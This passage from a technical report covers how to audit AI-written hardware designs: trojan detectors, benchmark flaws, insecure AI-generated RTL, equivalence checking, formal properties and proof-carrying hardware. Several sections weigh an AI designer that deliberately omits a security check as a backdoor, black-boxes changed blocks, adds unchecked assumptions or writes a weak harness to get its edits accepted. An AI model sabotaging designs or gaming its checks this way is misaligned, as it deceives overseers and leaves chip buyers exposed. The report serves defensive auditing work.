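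Scores for whole circuits can look much better. Whitten and colleagues cite a system that classified circuits as infected or clean with 98.95% accuracy. About half of its circuits were infected, presumably far more than an auditor would meet in practice. An engineer would also still have to find the trojan in any circuit it flagged.

### Following the data

Information-flow tracking checks whether data an attacker might want, such as an encryption key, can reach a public output. The auditor supplies the circuit and labels which data is secret and which outputs are public. The tool follows the secret label from gate to gate and reports any public output it reaches.

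For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If one input is secret and the other is 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is, so the output does not receive the secret input's label. If the other input is 1, the output equals the secret and receives the label.

Unlike structural analysis, this method has the advantage of not depending on what a trojan looks like. But if the tool follows labels only during a simulation, it can miss a trojan with a rare trigger, as any other test can, because a dormant trojan leaks nothing. A proof about information flow can cover every input. The labels also need exceptions. For example, encrypted text depends on the key, so a strict tool would report every correct encryption circuit as a leak unless the auditor marks its output as safe to release.

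Tracking secrets also can't catch a payload that stops the circuit. Shakya and colleagues list 24 Trust-Hub trojans that leak information and 34 that cause denial of service, with some trojans in more than one group. An auditor can instead label untrusted data and follow it into critical parts of a circuit, but has to know which parts are critical. The 2023 survey on information-flow tracking examines how the methods still need to improve before engineers can use them on real systems.

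### Graph neural networks

A netlist is a graph of gates connected by wires. A graph neural network gives each gate a list of numbers and repeatedly updates it from the lists of neighbouring gates. After a few rounds, each list reflects the gate's surroundings as well as the gate itself. A classifier then uses these lists to judge whether a single gate is part of a trojan or whether a whole module contains one. Other versions build the graph from RTL, to show how data moves between signals.

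Xiao, Wang and colleagues point out several weaknesses in graph-based detectors. One line of RTL can turn into thousands of gates, and the graph loses much of what the line meant. Developers also keep the number of message-passing rounds small, because too many make all the gates look alike, so the network uses information only from each gate's neighbourhood. Most of these detectors determine only whether a module contains a trojan, not where it is. *TrojanLoC* applies a language model to the RTL instead.

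The best graph-based results are still impressive. Whitten and colleagues report that one detector, SALTY, flagged 98.47% of trojan gates and correctly classified 98.14% of normal gates in circuits from families it hadn't trained on. But normal gates far outnumber trojan gates, by about 158 to 1 in the netlists that Whitten and colleagues used. At that ratio, SALTY's error rates would produce about three false alarms for every trojan gate it found.

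### How good are the Trust-Hub examples?

Most of these results depend on the Trust-Hub benchmarks. Shakya and colleagues listed 91 of them in 2017, including 51 in RTL, 25 in netlists and 12 in layouts. By 2023, Krieg counted 106. A benchmark usually comes with documentation of what the trojan does, where it is and, often, how to trigger it. Many also include a clean version of the circuit. Before the collection gave researchers a common standard, most tested their detectors on trojans they had made themselves.

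The collection is small by machine-learning standards. *The Seeker's Dilemma* (2024) criticises its lack of size and variety, and adds that detectors trained on it can be biased towards calling circuits infected. Shakya and colleagues published the trojans' locations so that researchers could score their results, but warned that using them beforehand might bias the detector.

Many of the benchmarks are also near-copies of each other, with different trojans in the same host circuit. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much this inflates the scores. They trained the same classifiers in different ways on 16 netlists built from five host circuits, and scored each classifier by F1, a number from 0 to 1 that is high only if a detector finds most trojan gates and raises few false alarms.

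| What the classifier hadn't seen in training | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| The tested gates, though it had seen others from the same netlist | 0.914 | 0.946 |
| The tested netlist, though it might have seen another version of the circuit | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| Any version of the tested circuit | 0.460 | 0.464 |

Only the last row closely resembles checking a new design, and there the random forest found 39% of the trojan gates. The classifiers found over 90% of the trojan gates in one circuit but at most 20% in another. Five circuits are too few to say how large the drop would be in general, as the researchers acknowledge. But Whitten and colleagues divided their gates at random, so their classifiers would probably also do worse on a new design.

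Krieg's criticism is more basic. Krieg argues that a useful benchmark needs a trojan that works as described, does harm, stays hidden and survives synthesis into gates. Krieg examined 83 designs, and only three met all four conditions. Some trojans worked in a simulation of the RTL but vanished or misbehaved after synthesis. In one encryption circuit, the trojan was supposed to wait for a rare sequence of inputs, but after synthesis it switched on as soon as the circuit started. Other trojans added files or connections that any engineer would notice. Krieg also used a SAT solver, a close relative of the SMT solver in Alive2, to look for inputs that would set off some of the netlist trojans, and in almost every case none existed.

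This casts doubt on much of the detection research. Xiao, Xu and colleagues, and Whitten and colleagues, both relied on the serial-port circuits and a standard set of older benchmark circuits, and none of the trojans that Krieg reviewed from those sets passed. The results still have some value, because a trojan that can't be set off may resemble a working one in structure, but they are weak evidence about a trojan made by a skilled attacker who tested it first.

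### Accidental flaws in AI-written circuits

AI systems also write insecure circuits without any sign of malice. The largest studies give a model a description of what a circuit should do, leave out the security requirements, and test the resulting circuit for both function and security.

*HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 924 tasks, about two-thirds of them in Verilog and the rest in C for the software that controls hardware. On the first attempt, the models met 74% to 94% of the functional requirements but only 28% to 43% of the security requirements. Feedback on functional errors raised the functional scores above 93%, but the security scores reached only 37% to 46%. Models that were better at programming in general didn't write noticeably more secure code unless the request mentioned security.

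Newer models have the same weakness. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, took 98 modules from real open-source chip projects and asked five models to write each one in four languages. One security test reads a buffer after an operation has finished to see whether secret data is still there. The models passed the functional tests in 73% to 79% of cases and the security tests in 14% to 35%. The models ran without extended reasoning, so these may not be their best results.

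The missing instructions explain much of the gap. In OpenTitan, one of the projects that supplied the modules, engineers list 283 security measures in separate configuration files, and none appears only in the functional description. A human designer would know to check those files. When the researchers named the relevant type of weakness in the request, security scores rose to between 56% and 64%, but functional scores fell to about the same range because the models often broke something else while adding the protections. The researchers' system, which works out the missing requirements before editing the circuit, passed both kinds of test in 61.6% of cases.

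Smaller studies support the same conclusion. In *Trusting the Machine*, Ibnat, Calzada and colleagues had seven commercial models write three common controllers, with and without security instructions. At least one security problem appeared in 31 of the 42 resulting designs. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old. They rarely broke the general security rules, and most of the violations concerned specialised rules for state machines, which are circuits that step through a fixed set of states. *LeakyHDL* (Awal, Di Campli and colleagues, 2026) examines side channels in cryptographic hardware, through which a circuit can leak the key even when it gives the right answer.

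Models can't be relied on to repair security flaws. *SecRTL-Bench* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 413 flawed circuits, and the repaired versions passed functional tests more often than security tests. A repaired circuit can therefore function correctly and still be vulnerable.

### Flaw or plant?

In an example from *HardSecBench*, a model writes the circuit description for a settings register that should lock after the first write. The normal route to the register enforces the lock, but a second route, which lets other parts of the system write to the register directly, doesn't check it, so an attacker can change settings that should be permanent.

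An auditor who finds that a security check is missing can't tell why from the circuit. The model may never have seen the security requirement, or it may have deliberately left the check out to create a backdoor.

The high rate of honest errors further weakens the evidence. Suppose that honest models omit a check like this 70% of the time and a saboteur always omits it. Finding the omission then multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. An auditor who had put the chance of sabotage at 1 in 1,000 would raise it to about 1.4 in 1,000. Unexplained logic triggered by one particular 64-bit number is much stronger evidence of sabotage, because honest mistakes seldom produce it.

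Repeating the task doesn't settle whether the model omitted the check deliberately. Chen, Shuai and colleagues found that a model's independent attempts often had similar security weaknesses, so a careless model may make the same omission every time, as a consistent saboteur would. Giving the task to models from other developers is more informative. If most of them also omit the check, an innocent explanation becomes more plausible, though sabotage by the original model remains possible. Records of what the original model read and which instructions it received may help too.

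Most of the trojan detectors look for suspicious logic that somebody has added, so they wouldn't flag a circuit whose problem is missing logic. To find what is missing, the auditor needs a security requirement to check the circuit against.

### Have trojans turned up in real products?

Krieg wrote in 2023 that nobody had reported a real hardware trojan attack. Several allegations are well known, but nobody has publicly confirmed that any of them involved a deliberate trojan.

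The oldest case concerns an Israeli air strike on Syria in 2007, which Syrian radar apparently failed to detect. In 2008, *IEEE Spectrum* reported speculation that a hidden "kill switch" in the radar's chips was responsible. No public evidence has confirmed this, and there are other explanations, such as electronic jamming.

A 2012 claim by Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods has better technical evidence. They examined the ProASIC3, a user-configurable chip (FPGA) with military customers, and found an undocumented key that gave access to protected functions. They called it a backdoor. The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied that it had designed any feature to bypass its customers' security, and said the researchers were describing an internal test facility. The dispute is mainly about whether the access still worked in chips that customers received and what its purpose was. The purpose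 matters because a facility left over from testing would be a serious flaw but not a trojan.

The most famous allegation came in October 2018, when *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon, among others. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Bloomberg stood by the story and published a longer version in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Even if the story is true, checking the RTL or netlist of the server's processor wouldn't have revealed a separate chip soldered onto the board.

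## Equivalence checking of circuits

An auditor who has a trusted earlier version of a circuit can check for trojans without knowing what they look like, by proving that the changed circuit gives the same outputs as the old one for every permitted input. Chip designers call this equivalence checking. They mostly use it to confirm that a synthesis tool has turned their RTL into a matching netlist, but the same tools can compare a circuit before and after an AI system edits it.

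### Searching for one difference

The usual method searches for a single input on which the two circuits disagree. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*, describe the standard way to set up the search:

1. Connect each input of the reference circuit to the matching input of the changed circuit, so that both always receive the same values.
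2. Join each pair of matching outputs with an exclusive-or (XOR) gate, which outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ.
3. Feed all the XOR gates into one OR gate, which outputs 1 if any pair of outputs differs.
4. Ask a SAT solver whether any input makes this final output 1.

Engineers call the combined circuit a miter. If the solver finds an input that makes the final output 1, that input is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by simulating both circuits. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

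Suppose the reference circuit computes a AND (b OR c), and an AI system suggests two replacements. One computes (a AND b) OR (a AND c), and the other computes a AND (b XOR c).

| a | b | c | a AND (b OR c) | (a AND b) OR (a AND c) | a AND (b XOR c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
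| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first replacement matches the reference on all eight inputs. The second is wrong only when a, b and c are all 1, so a tester could try seven of the eight inputs and miss the fault. The expressions b OR c and b XOR c differ only when b and c are both 1, so the miter's final output simplifies to a AND b AND c, which reveals the fault without testing any inputs.

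A SAT solver works on logical conditions, so a program first rewrites each gate as a few of them. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output g, the conditions are that a is 1 if g is 1, b is 1 if g is 1, and g is 1 if a and b are both 1. The solver tries values and follows their consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it adds a condition that rules out the combination of values that caused it. One such condition can exclude an enormous number of inputs, so a solver can often settle a question about 2¹²⁸ inputs, which are too many to test one by one.

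Equivalence checking is much better than testing at finding rare triggers. If only one 64-bit value triggers a trojan, a solver can work backwards from the difference in outputs to the gates that detect the value, and find the input that activates them. But this works only if the auditor has a version of the circuit without the trojan to compare against.

### Cutting a large design into smaller proofs

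A whole chip is too big for one query, so engineers cut it at the registers. At each clock tick, the registers store new values that the gates between them computed from the previous ones. If every register in the old design has a partner in the new one, the checker can treat the stored values as extra inputs and the values about to be stored as extra outputs. It then has to compare only the gates between registers, a method called combinational equivalence checking. If the partners start with equal values and the gates always compute equal next values, the two designs match at every clock tick.

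The checker can also work on one output at a time. Each output depends only on its cone, the logic reached by tracing back from that output to the inputs. In the four-bit adder, the lowest sum bit depends on only two input bits, while the final carry depends on all eight.

Some cones are still too large, so the checker looks for matching points inside them. It runs both circuits on random inputs and notes which pairs of internal signals always agree. Starting near the inputs, it tries to prove that the signals in each pair are equal, and merges those it can. In two versions of the adder, it might first prove that the carries out of the lowest column are equal, then use that result to prove the next column. By the time it reaches the outputs, it has merged much of the two circuits. *RTLREX* (2026), a system that recovers RTL from netlists, uses the same approach when a direct comparison is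 inconclusive, combining smaller proofs.

Multipliers are well known to be hard to check for equivalence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers can't prove within 12 hours that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers are equal. Exact probability-based simulation takes four minutes to do the same proof.

That method gives each input a chosen probability of being 1. For the three-input example, the probabilities are 1/3 for a, 1/5 for b and 1/17 for c. The eight rows of the table then have probabilities of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 out of 255, in some order. Every set of rows adds up to a different total, so two circuits have the same probability of outputting 1 only if they are equivalent. That probability is 21/255 for the reference circuit and the first replacement, and 20/255 for the faulty replacement. The missing 1/255 is the probability that a, b and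 c are all 1.

In effect, simulation stores a signal's whole truth table as one number, which doubles in length with every extra input. Two 16-bit operands have 32 input bits, so each signal needs about half a gigabyte. The combined checker therefore chooses between simulation and a SAT solver for each pair of signals. In one industrial circuit, the solver took 15 minutes on a pair with 26 inputs, while simulation took 0.65 seconds. For pairs with 64 inputs, simulation couldn't finish in an hour, but the solver took less than a hundredth of a second. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, the combined checker proved 23 more than a standard open-source tool did.

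Engineers also break up the work by hand. In *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence*, KiranKumar, Gupta and Bindumadhava (2014) describe doing this on graphics processors at Intel. They proved the largest blocks separately, then turned them into black boxes when comparing the whole design. The checker ignores what is inside a black box and only confirms that both designs send it the same inputs and handle its outputs the same way.

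Black-boxing a block is sound if somebody has already proved its two versions equivalent. Otherwise, the comparison will miss any change inside the block. The Intel engineers warn against accidentally black-boxing a block that the change affects. An AI agent that sets up its own check could black-box such a block by accident or on purpose, so a reviewer should see the list of black boxes along with the result.

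For some arithmetic units, Intel's engineers used equivalence checking to compare each new version with one that had already passed, which took less than an hour on one machine. The formal method they had been using took three to five days and ten machines. Many changes that passed the quick test suite also failed the equivalence check.

### When registers have moved

Designers sometimes move registers to make a chip run faster. The time between clock ticks has to be long enough for a signal to travel the slowest path from one register to the next, so moving a register partway along a slow path can shorten that time. This is called retiming, and an AI system asked to speed up a circuit may well try it.

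*Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (Seufert and Scholl, 2026) gives a small example of retiming. In the original circuit, two registers, a and b, feed an AND gate. The retimed circuit puts the AND gate first and stores its result in a single register, c. Both circuits produce the same outputs at every tick, but a combinational checker can't pair two registers with one.

A sequential equivalence checker can handle this because it considers how the circuits behave over time. It needs an invariant, a statement about the registers of both circuits that is always true. Here the invariant is that c equals a AND b. If x and y are the circuit's inputs, the proof has three parts:

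- The invariant holds at the start. If all the registers start at 0, it does, because 0 AND 0 is 0.
- If it holds at one tick, it holds at the next. The new values of a and b are x and y, and the new value of c is x AND y.
- Whenever it holds, the outputs are equal. The old circuit outputs a AND b, and the new one outputs c.

Together these cover any number of ticks. The starting values matter, because the first outputs would differ if a and b started at 1 and c started at 0.

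Finding the invariant is the hard part. If a tool has only moved registers, a program can reconstruct the moves and work out the invariant from them. Rewriting the gates afterwards can make this impossible. A checker may also get stuck on false alarms, which are combinations of register values that would make the outputs differ but never occur. It then has to prove that the circuit can't reach them, and a circuit with 100 registers has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Combinational checking is coNP-complete and general sequential checking is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe is harder.

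It takes less computation to prove equivalence for only a limited number of ticks. *ChipArc* (2026) describes AI agents that optimise an encryption circuit. Their checker covers every permitted input sequence up to twice the longest measured delay, plus eight ticks. That should catch most mistakes in a calculation that finishes within that time, but not a time-bomb trojan that counts to a billion before it acts. Anyone reporting a passed sequential check should therefore give the number of ticks covered, or say that there was no limit.

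Clock gating raises similar difficulties. It saves power by stopping the clock in idle parts of a circuit, and a mistake can leave a register holding an old value. KiranKumar and colleagues point out that test suites don't always cover every case in which the clock stops. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), four AI agents take turns to add clock gating to a design. Every edit must pass a sequential check against the original design, and if an edit fails, the agent gets the error messages. An edit that passes must also reduce power, meet the timing target and add no more than 10% to the original area. After ten failed attempts, the system discards the agent's changes.

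### Proofs that depend on an assumption

A circuit that multiplies two unsigned four-bit numbers might have a nine-bit output. The largest product is 15 × 15 = 225, and eight bits can hold numbers up to 255, so the ninth bit is always 0. An AI system can remove that bit, and a checker can prove that the change is correct for all 256 pairs of operands.

Now suppose each operand arrives on five wires, but the block that supplies them never sends a number above 15. The checker analyzes only the multiplier, so it rejects the change. Its counterexample might be 16 × 16 = 256, which comes out as 0 without the ninth bit. If an engineer adds the assumption that both operands are below 16, the change passes.

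That assumption would become false if somebody later changed the other block to use all five bits. Products could then reach 31 × 31 = 961, which takes ten bits, and the multiplier would give wrong answers even though nobody had changed it and its proof was correct. The same problem could arise with the "unnecessary" bits that AlphaEvolve removed from a TPU circuit, because whether a bit is unnecessary can depend on what the rest of the chip sends.

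Assumptions like this are routine. The Intel engineers limited their checks to valid inputs because including invalid ones made the proofs harder and added little. The safest course is to prove each assumption as a property of the neighbouring block and repeat the proof whenever that block changes.

Assumptions can also contradict each other. If one requires an operand to be below 16 and another requires it to be above 20, no inputs remain, and the checker will report that any two circuits are equivalent. KiranKumar and colleagues also confirmed that signals that should differ did, which is a good way to catch such an empty proof. An AI system that can add assumptions freely could get almost any change accepted, so somebody else should control the assumptions.

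### A checker behind an AI designer

A counterexample shows where a circuit goes wrong, so researchers have begun to use equivalence checkers to help AI systems correct their work. *FormalRTL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a C program that defines what the circuit should compute. AI agents split the program into its functions and write RTL for each one. A checker compares the RTL with the C code. If the two don't match, another agent receives the counterexample and tries to fix the RTL, up to 20 times.

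The researchers tried this 20 times on each of 23 floating-point arithmetic modules, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Between 5% and 95% of first attempts passed, depending on the module. After corrections, 70% to 100% passed. The table shows some of the larger modules. HiFloat8 is an eight-bit number format for Huawei's AI chips.

| Module | Lines of RTL, including parts | Passed at first | Passed after corrections |
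|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit adder | 1,130 | 65% | 100% |
| Subtraction step inside that adder | 700 | 5% | 95% |
| HiFloat8 adder | 818 | 70% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 adder, spread over several ticks | 982 | 20% | 70% |
| HiFloat8 multiplier | 684 | 95% | 100% |
| HiFloat8 multiplier, spread over several ticks | 757 | 60% | 80% |

Each rate is for a single module whose parts have already passed, so the chance of completing a whole design in one go is lower. Both sequential versions did clearly worse than their combinational counterparts. Counterexamples raised the success rate on one module from 55% to 95%. Splitting up the work also helped, since an agent that had to write the whole 16-bit adder at once never succeeded.

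The proven circuits weren't especially good. The AI's HiFloat8 multiplier took up 37% more area than an engineer's and had an 85% longer delay. The check also has a weakness. The agent writes both the RTL and the harness, which is the code that connects the RTL to the C program and determines when to compare their outputs. If the harness is wrong, the proof may cover less than it seems to. The researchers reduce this risk by giving the agent examples of correct harnesses, but an auditor would still want someone independent to review the one it wrote.

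*FormalRTL* creates new circuits. *LongRTL* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to this report's subject because it rewrites existing RTL to make the circuit smaller, faster and more power-efficient. The system divides a design into pieces that resemble familiar circuits, has GPT-4o rewrite each piece, and reassembles the results.

All 14 single-module designs in *LongRTL*'s main test passed the equivalence checks. The designs had 77 to 638 lines, and the rewriting cut delay, area and power by about a quarter on average. GPT-4o on its own succeeded on six of the designs, Gemini on five, and RTLRewriter, an earlier system for the same task, on seven. RTLRewriter passed every design with fewer than 200 lines and none of the longer ones. *LongRTL* regenerates any piece that fails a check, which probably accounts for some of its advantage.

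The perfect score may not mean 14 complete proofs, because the researchers combine simulation, a SAT-based combinational check and a tool that reasons about arithmetic, and don't specify which of these settled each design. They also tried four larger designs of 1,034 to 2,195 lines, and report improvements of about 15% but no table of pass rates.

The reliability of results like these depends on the check, and ordinary tests can be a very poor check. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference the check makes on 1,114 tasks built from real designs in Tiny Tapeout, a project that lets many people share the manufacture of small chips. In each task, one module, 118 lines long on average, was removed, and a model had to write it again from the surrounding code.

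In a trial with three models, 95% to 97% of the valid Verilog modules passed the projects' own tests. Equivalence checking gave far lower scores. The best of 11 open models, Qwen3-Coder, wrote valid Verilog in 87% of its attempts, but only 23% were provably equivalent to the original module.

Much of this gap comes from poor tests. The typical project's tests exercised only about 67% of the design and checked only once whether a result was right. But the proof may also have been too strict in some cases. The models had no specification to follow, and a new module could work in the chip but fail the comparison because it differed from the original only on inputs that the rest of the chip never sends. Newer models would probably score higher, but the lesson about tests would still apply.

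Some benchmarks already use equivalence checking instead of tests. *VeriInteresting* (2026) contrasts VerilogEval, which runs a fixed set of tests, with VeriThoughts, which uses Yosys to prove that an AI-written circuit matches the reference.

An AI system can also estimate, without proof, whether two circuits are equivalent. According to Zheng and colleagues, DeepRTL2, a model trained for this, was right 68.1% of the time. Its estimates could help engineers choose which candidates to check first, but they are much too unreliable to replace the check.

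### What a pass leaves open

If the reference circuit contains a fault, such as a trojan, a new version with the same fault will pass an equivalence check. A company that buys an IP core often has no trusted earlier version to compare it with. In the *ChipArc* project, the reference was itself an AI-generated design. AI-written tests have the same problem, because the expected answer can be wrong. *VHDLSuite* (2026) describes a test that should have required the top 20 bits of a 64-bit number to be 1, but the model had written a different constant.

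Comparing several independent designs can help when there is no trusted reference. Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NoTB*, gave the same circuit descriptions to four models from different developers and had each model write five versions of each circuit. A sequential checker then grouped the versions it could prove equivalent to each other. In 19 of the 70 tasks the researchers could evaluate, the largest group included designs from all four models, and in 18 of those 19 the design passed the benchmark's tests. Choosing the largest group in every task, however few models agreed, gave a design that passed in 44 of the 70.

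The proof mattered here as well. When the researchers instead grouped designs by how they behaved in AI-written tests, 43% to 84% of four-model agreements were correct, depending on which model had written the tests. Still, in the one failure among the 19, four separately trained models produced circuits that were provably equivalent but wrong. The method also reached four-model agreement on only 27% of the tasks, and these models are no longer new.

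Another difficulty is behaviour that the design leaves undefined. Some registers have no set starting value, so in a real chip they may start as 0 or 1. A checker can then find that a circuit isn't equivalent to itself, because a register might be 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. KiranKumar and colleagues first set all such registers to 0 and confirmed that the designs matched, then removed that restriction to see whether the unknown values could reach an output. If an auditor stops after the first step, the check doesn't cover how the chip behaves when one of these registers starts at 1.

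Ghorab and colleagues faced a similar problem when building their benchmark. They used one general script to compare each of 3,062 original modules with itself, and kept only the 1,114 that passed. The others weren't necessarily faulty, and many might have passed with a script adjusted to suit them. So setting up a check can take skilled work even when the answer should be obvious.

Equivalence checking covers only the values that circuits compute. A circuit can pass and still be too slow, so engineers check timing separately. It can also leak secrets. To protect a secret bit k from someone who measures the chip's power use, designers may combine it with a random bit r, so that the wires carry k XOR r. Applying r again at the end restores k, because (k XOR r) XOR r = k. A version that leaves out r gives the same result and passes the check, but its wires carry k itself.

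Safety features can disappear in the same way. Some circuits contain three copies of important logic and take a majority vote, so that they keep working if one copy fails. Because all three copies agree in a working chip, the checker will accept a design with only one. An AI system whose goal is to reduce area has an incentive to remove the other two, unless it has been told to keep them.

The checker may also have bugs. A counterexample is easy to confirm by simulation, but a verdict of "equivalent" requires more trust in the checker. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes SAT solvers that log their proofs so that a separate program can check them. The log covers only the formula the solver received, so an error in translating the circuit into that formula could still go unnoticed. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* (2018) proves that a program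 for merging matching signals never changes what the circuit computes.

Sequential checkers are further behind in certifying their results. They often combine several programs that transform the circuit before anything is proved, which makes it hard to produce a single certificate for the whole result. Seufert and Scholl built a checker that produces one, even for circuits with moved registers, and know of no other dedicated equivalence checker that can. On their test circuits, their checker did far better than the general-purpose program that had won the latest hardware-checking competition.

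Some changes are supposed to alter what a circuit does. If an AI system adds a new instruction to a processor, the old and new designs shouldn't be equivalent. Intel's engineers handled this by assuming that the new feature was switched off and proving that everything else still worked as before. The new instruction itself has no old circuit to compare it with, so somebody has to write down what it must and must not do.

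## Proving what a design must never do

A circuit that an AI system designed from scratch, like a new processor instruction, has no trusted earlier version to compare it with. An auditor can still prove properties of the circuit, but has to start from a specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do.

A complete specification defines the correct output for every input, and writing one can take as long as designing the circuit. For security, auditors more often write a list of properties, which are short statements that must be true however the rest of the circuit works.

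### Bad events and leaked secrets

A safety property is a claim that a bad event never happens. The settings register in *HardSecBench* could be changed through a second route that ignored its lock. The safety property for this register is that if the lock is on at one clock tick, the register holds the same value at the next. An attempt to prove this property will fail even if the person who wrote it didn't know about the second route, because it covers every way of changing the register.

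A short sequence of events is enough to break a safety property. Here, someone writes 5, which turns the lock on, and then writes 9 by the second route. It is harder to show that a design violates a requirement that something good eventually happens, such as every request getting an answer, because the answer might still come later. Engineers can turn this requirement into a safety property by adding a deadline, such as "every request gets an answer within 20 ticks". A trojan that freezes the circuit would break that property.

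Chip designers usually write such properties as assertions in SystemVerilog, an extension of Verilog. According to Zheng and colleagues, a useful assertion must be valid code, match the intended requirement, and refer to the right signals at the right tick. Timing mistakes are easy to make. For example, an assertion that compared the register with itself at the same tick, instead of with its value at the next tick, would always be true, so it would prove nothing about the lock.

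An information-flow property requires that a secret input, such as an encryption key, never affect a public output. A single run isn't enough to check this, because it doesn't show whether a different key would have changed the output. The definition therefore compares two copies of the circuit that receive the same public inputs but different secrets, and requires their public outputs to match at every tick.

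A circuit with two public inputs, a and t, and a secret bit k outputs a when t is 0 and k when t is 1. To check whether it leaks k, we can give the same public inputs to two copies of the circuit, one with k = 0 and the other with k = 1. When a = 0 and t = 1, the first copy outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so the circuit leaks k. In a trojan, t would come from a rare trigger, but a SAT solver can still search for public inputs that make the two outputs differ. This search is much like the one used in equivalence checking, except that both copies are the same circuit.

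Tools that label secret data and track the labels from gate to gate only approximate this definition. A simple tool of this kind would report a leak from k XOR k when k is secret, even though the result is always 0. Comparing two copies of the design gives the right answer but doubles the size of the problem.

### How to prove a property

Suppose a four-bit counter starts at 0 and adds 2 at every tick, so it returns to 0 after 14. The value 7 would switch on a test mode, and the designers want to prove that the counter never reaches 7.

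A model checker works through the states that the circuit can reach. This counter can reach only eight, the even numbers from 0 to 14, so the model checker reports that the property holds. If the counter added 3 instead, it would reach 7 at the 13th tick. The model checker would return the sequence of values leading there, which an engineer could replay in a simulator. A check limited to ten ticks would miss the fault. On a large design, a model checker may run out of time or memory and return no answer.

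Induction, the method used in the proof for the retimed circuit, avoids checking states one by one. For the counter that starts at 0 and adds 2 each tick, the property that it never reaches 7 holds at the start, but the induction step fails because a counter at 5 would go to 7 next. The counter never reaches 5, but the property alone doesn't rule that out. We can fix this by proving the stronger property that the counter is always even, which holds because 0 is even and adding 2 keeps it even. Since 7 is odd, the counter never reaches it. Anyone can recheck the invariant from a successful induction. When induction fails, it produces a step that breaks the property, but that step may start from a state that never occurs.

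In an interactive proof, a person or a language model writes the argument in a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq, which checks it. A single theorem can cover counters of every width, whereas a model checker normally has to check each width separately. If the attempt stalls, the property may be false, or the author may not have found the right argument.

### Hardware delivered with a proof

Finding the invariant "the counter is always even" may take a long search, but checking it only requires answering three short questions. In proof-carrying hardware, the supplier therefore finds a proof and delivers it with the design, and the buyer only runs a checker. George Necula proposed the same arrangement for software in 1997, and Love, Jin and Makris's *Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property* (2012) applied it to the circuit blocks that companies buy and sell.

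Guo, Dutta and colleagues, in *Pre-Silicon Security Verification and Validation*, describe the exchange:

1. The buyer sends the supplier a functional specification and a list of security properties.
2. The supplier writes the circuit in an HDL, translates the circuit and the properties into Coq's language, and proves that the circuit has the properties.
3. The supplier delivers the HDL code together with the proofs.
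4. The buyer translates the delivered code and the properties again, then runs Coq's checker on the supplier's proofs.

The buyer's own translation matters because a dishonest supplier could otherwise prove a theorem about one circuit and ship another.

*Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3* (Isenberg and Wehrheim, 2014) measured how much work the buyer saves. The supplier's program searched for an invariant showing that a multiplier always matched its specification. The buyer's tool then only had to check the invariant.

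| Multiplier | Supplier's search | Buyer's check |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.28 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| 32-bit | 55 seconds | 0.04 seconds |
| 64-bit | 11 minutes | 0.11 seconds |
| 128-bit | 20.5 hours | 0.17 seconds |

The proofs were under 1.5 kilobytes each, compared with up to 700 megabytes for an earlier method. Multipliers seem to suit this approach unusually well, since the check was between 2.6 and about 675 times faster than the search on five circuits from a verification competition.

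Someone who tampers with the delivery can't trick the buyer into accepting a false claim. The buyer rejects any proof that fails the check, and an altered proof that passes is still valid, so the property holds. For the same reason, the buyer can rely on properties proved by an AI system without knowing whether the system was competent, careless or hostile. The buyer still has to trust the tool that translates the circuit into logic, the checker and the properties themselves.

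Guo and colleagues consider the set of properties the most important part of the scheme. They argue that a complete set would expose any malicious logic, and they suggest a shared library so buyers don't have to start from nothing. A library would help, but it isn't clear how a buyer could know the set was complete.

The early trials covered small, well-known designs. Jin and Makris (2013), in *A Proof-Carrying Based Framework For Trusted Microprocessor Ip*, used a small set of properties to detect malicious changes to an 8051, a simple and very old microprocessor. Guo and colleagues describe work on circuits for the DES and AES encryption standards. In that work, every signal has a sensitivity level as well as a logical value, and the levels change from one clock tick to the next. The buyer examines which signals are sensitive at the start and which are still sensitive once the levels have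 settled, then checks the proof.

The researchers also applied the method to netlists and found a weakness that isn't visible in RTL. Design tools add scan chains, which link a chip's registers so that factory testers can read their contents. A formal analysis proved that a circuit with a scan chain can violate the secrecy property. The risk is real, but scan chains are standard, so a buyer who insisted on the strict property would reject many ordinary chips. The buyer has to write an exception, for example that secrets stay hidden while test mode is off, and then make sure that nobody can turn test mode on.

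### From specification to binary and processor

The best-known proof that reaches a binary is about seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart. In 2009, its developers proved that the C code did what the specification required, and they later extended the proof to the binary for some types of processor. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the proofs, users of those versions no longer have to trust the compiler or the linker. A trusting-trust attack that altered the kernel's behaviour would make the binary proof fail. The group also proved that the specification enforces the intended security properties. According to seL4's site, these include preventing information leaks.

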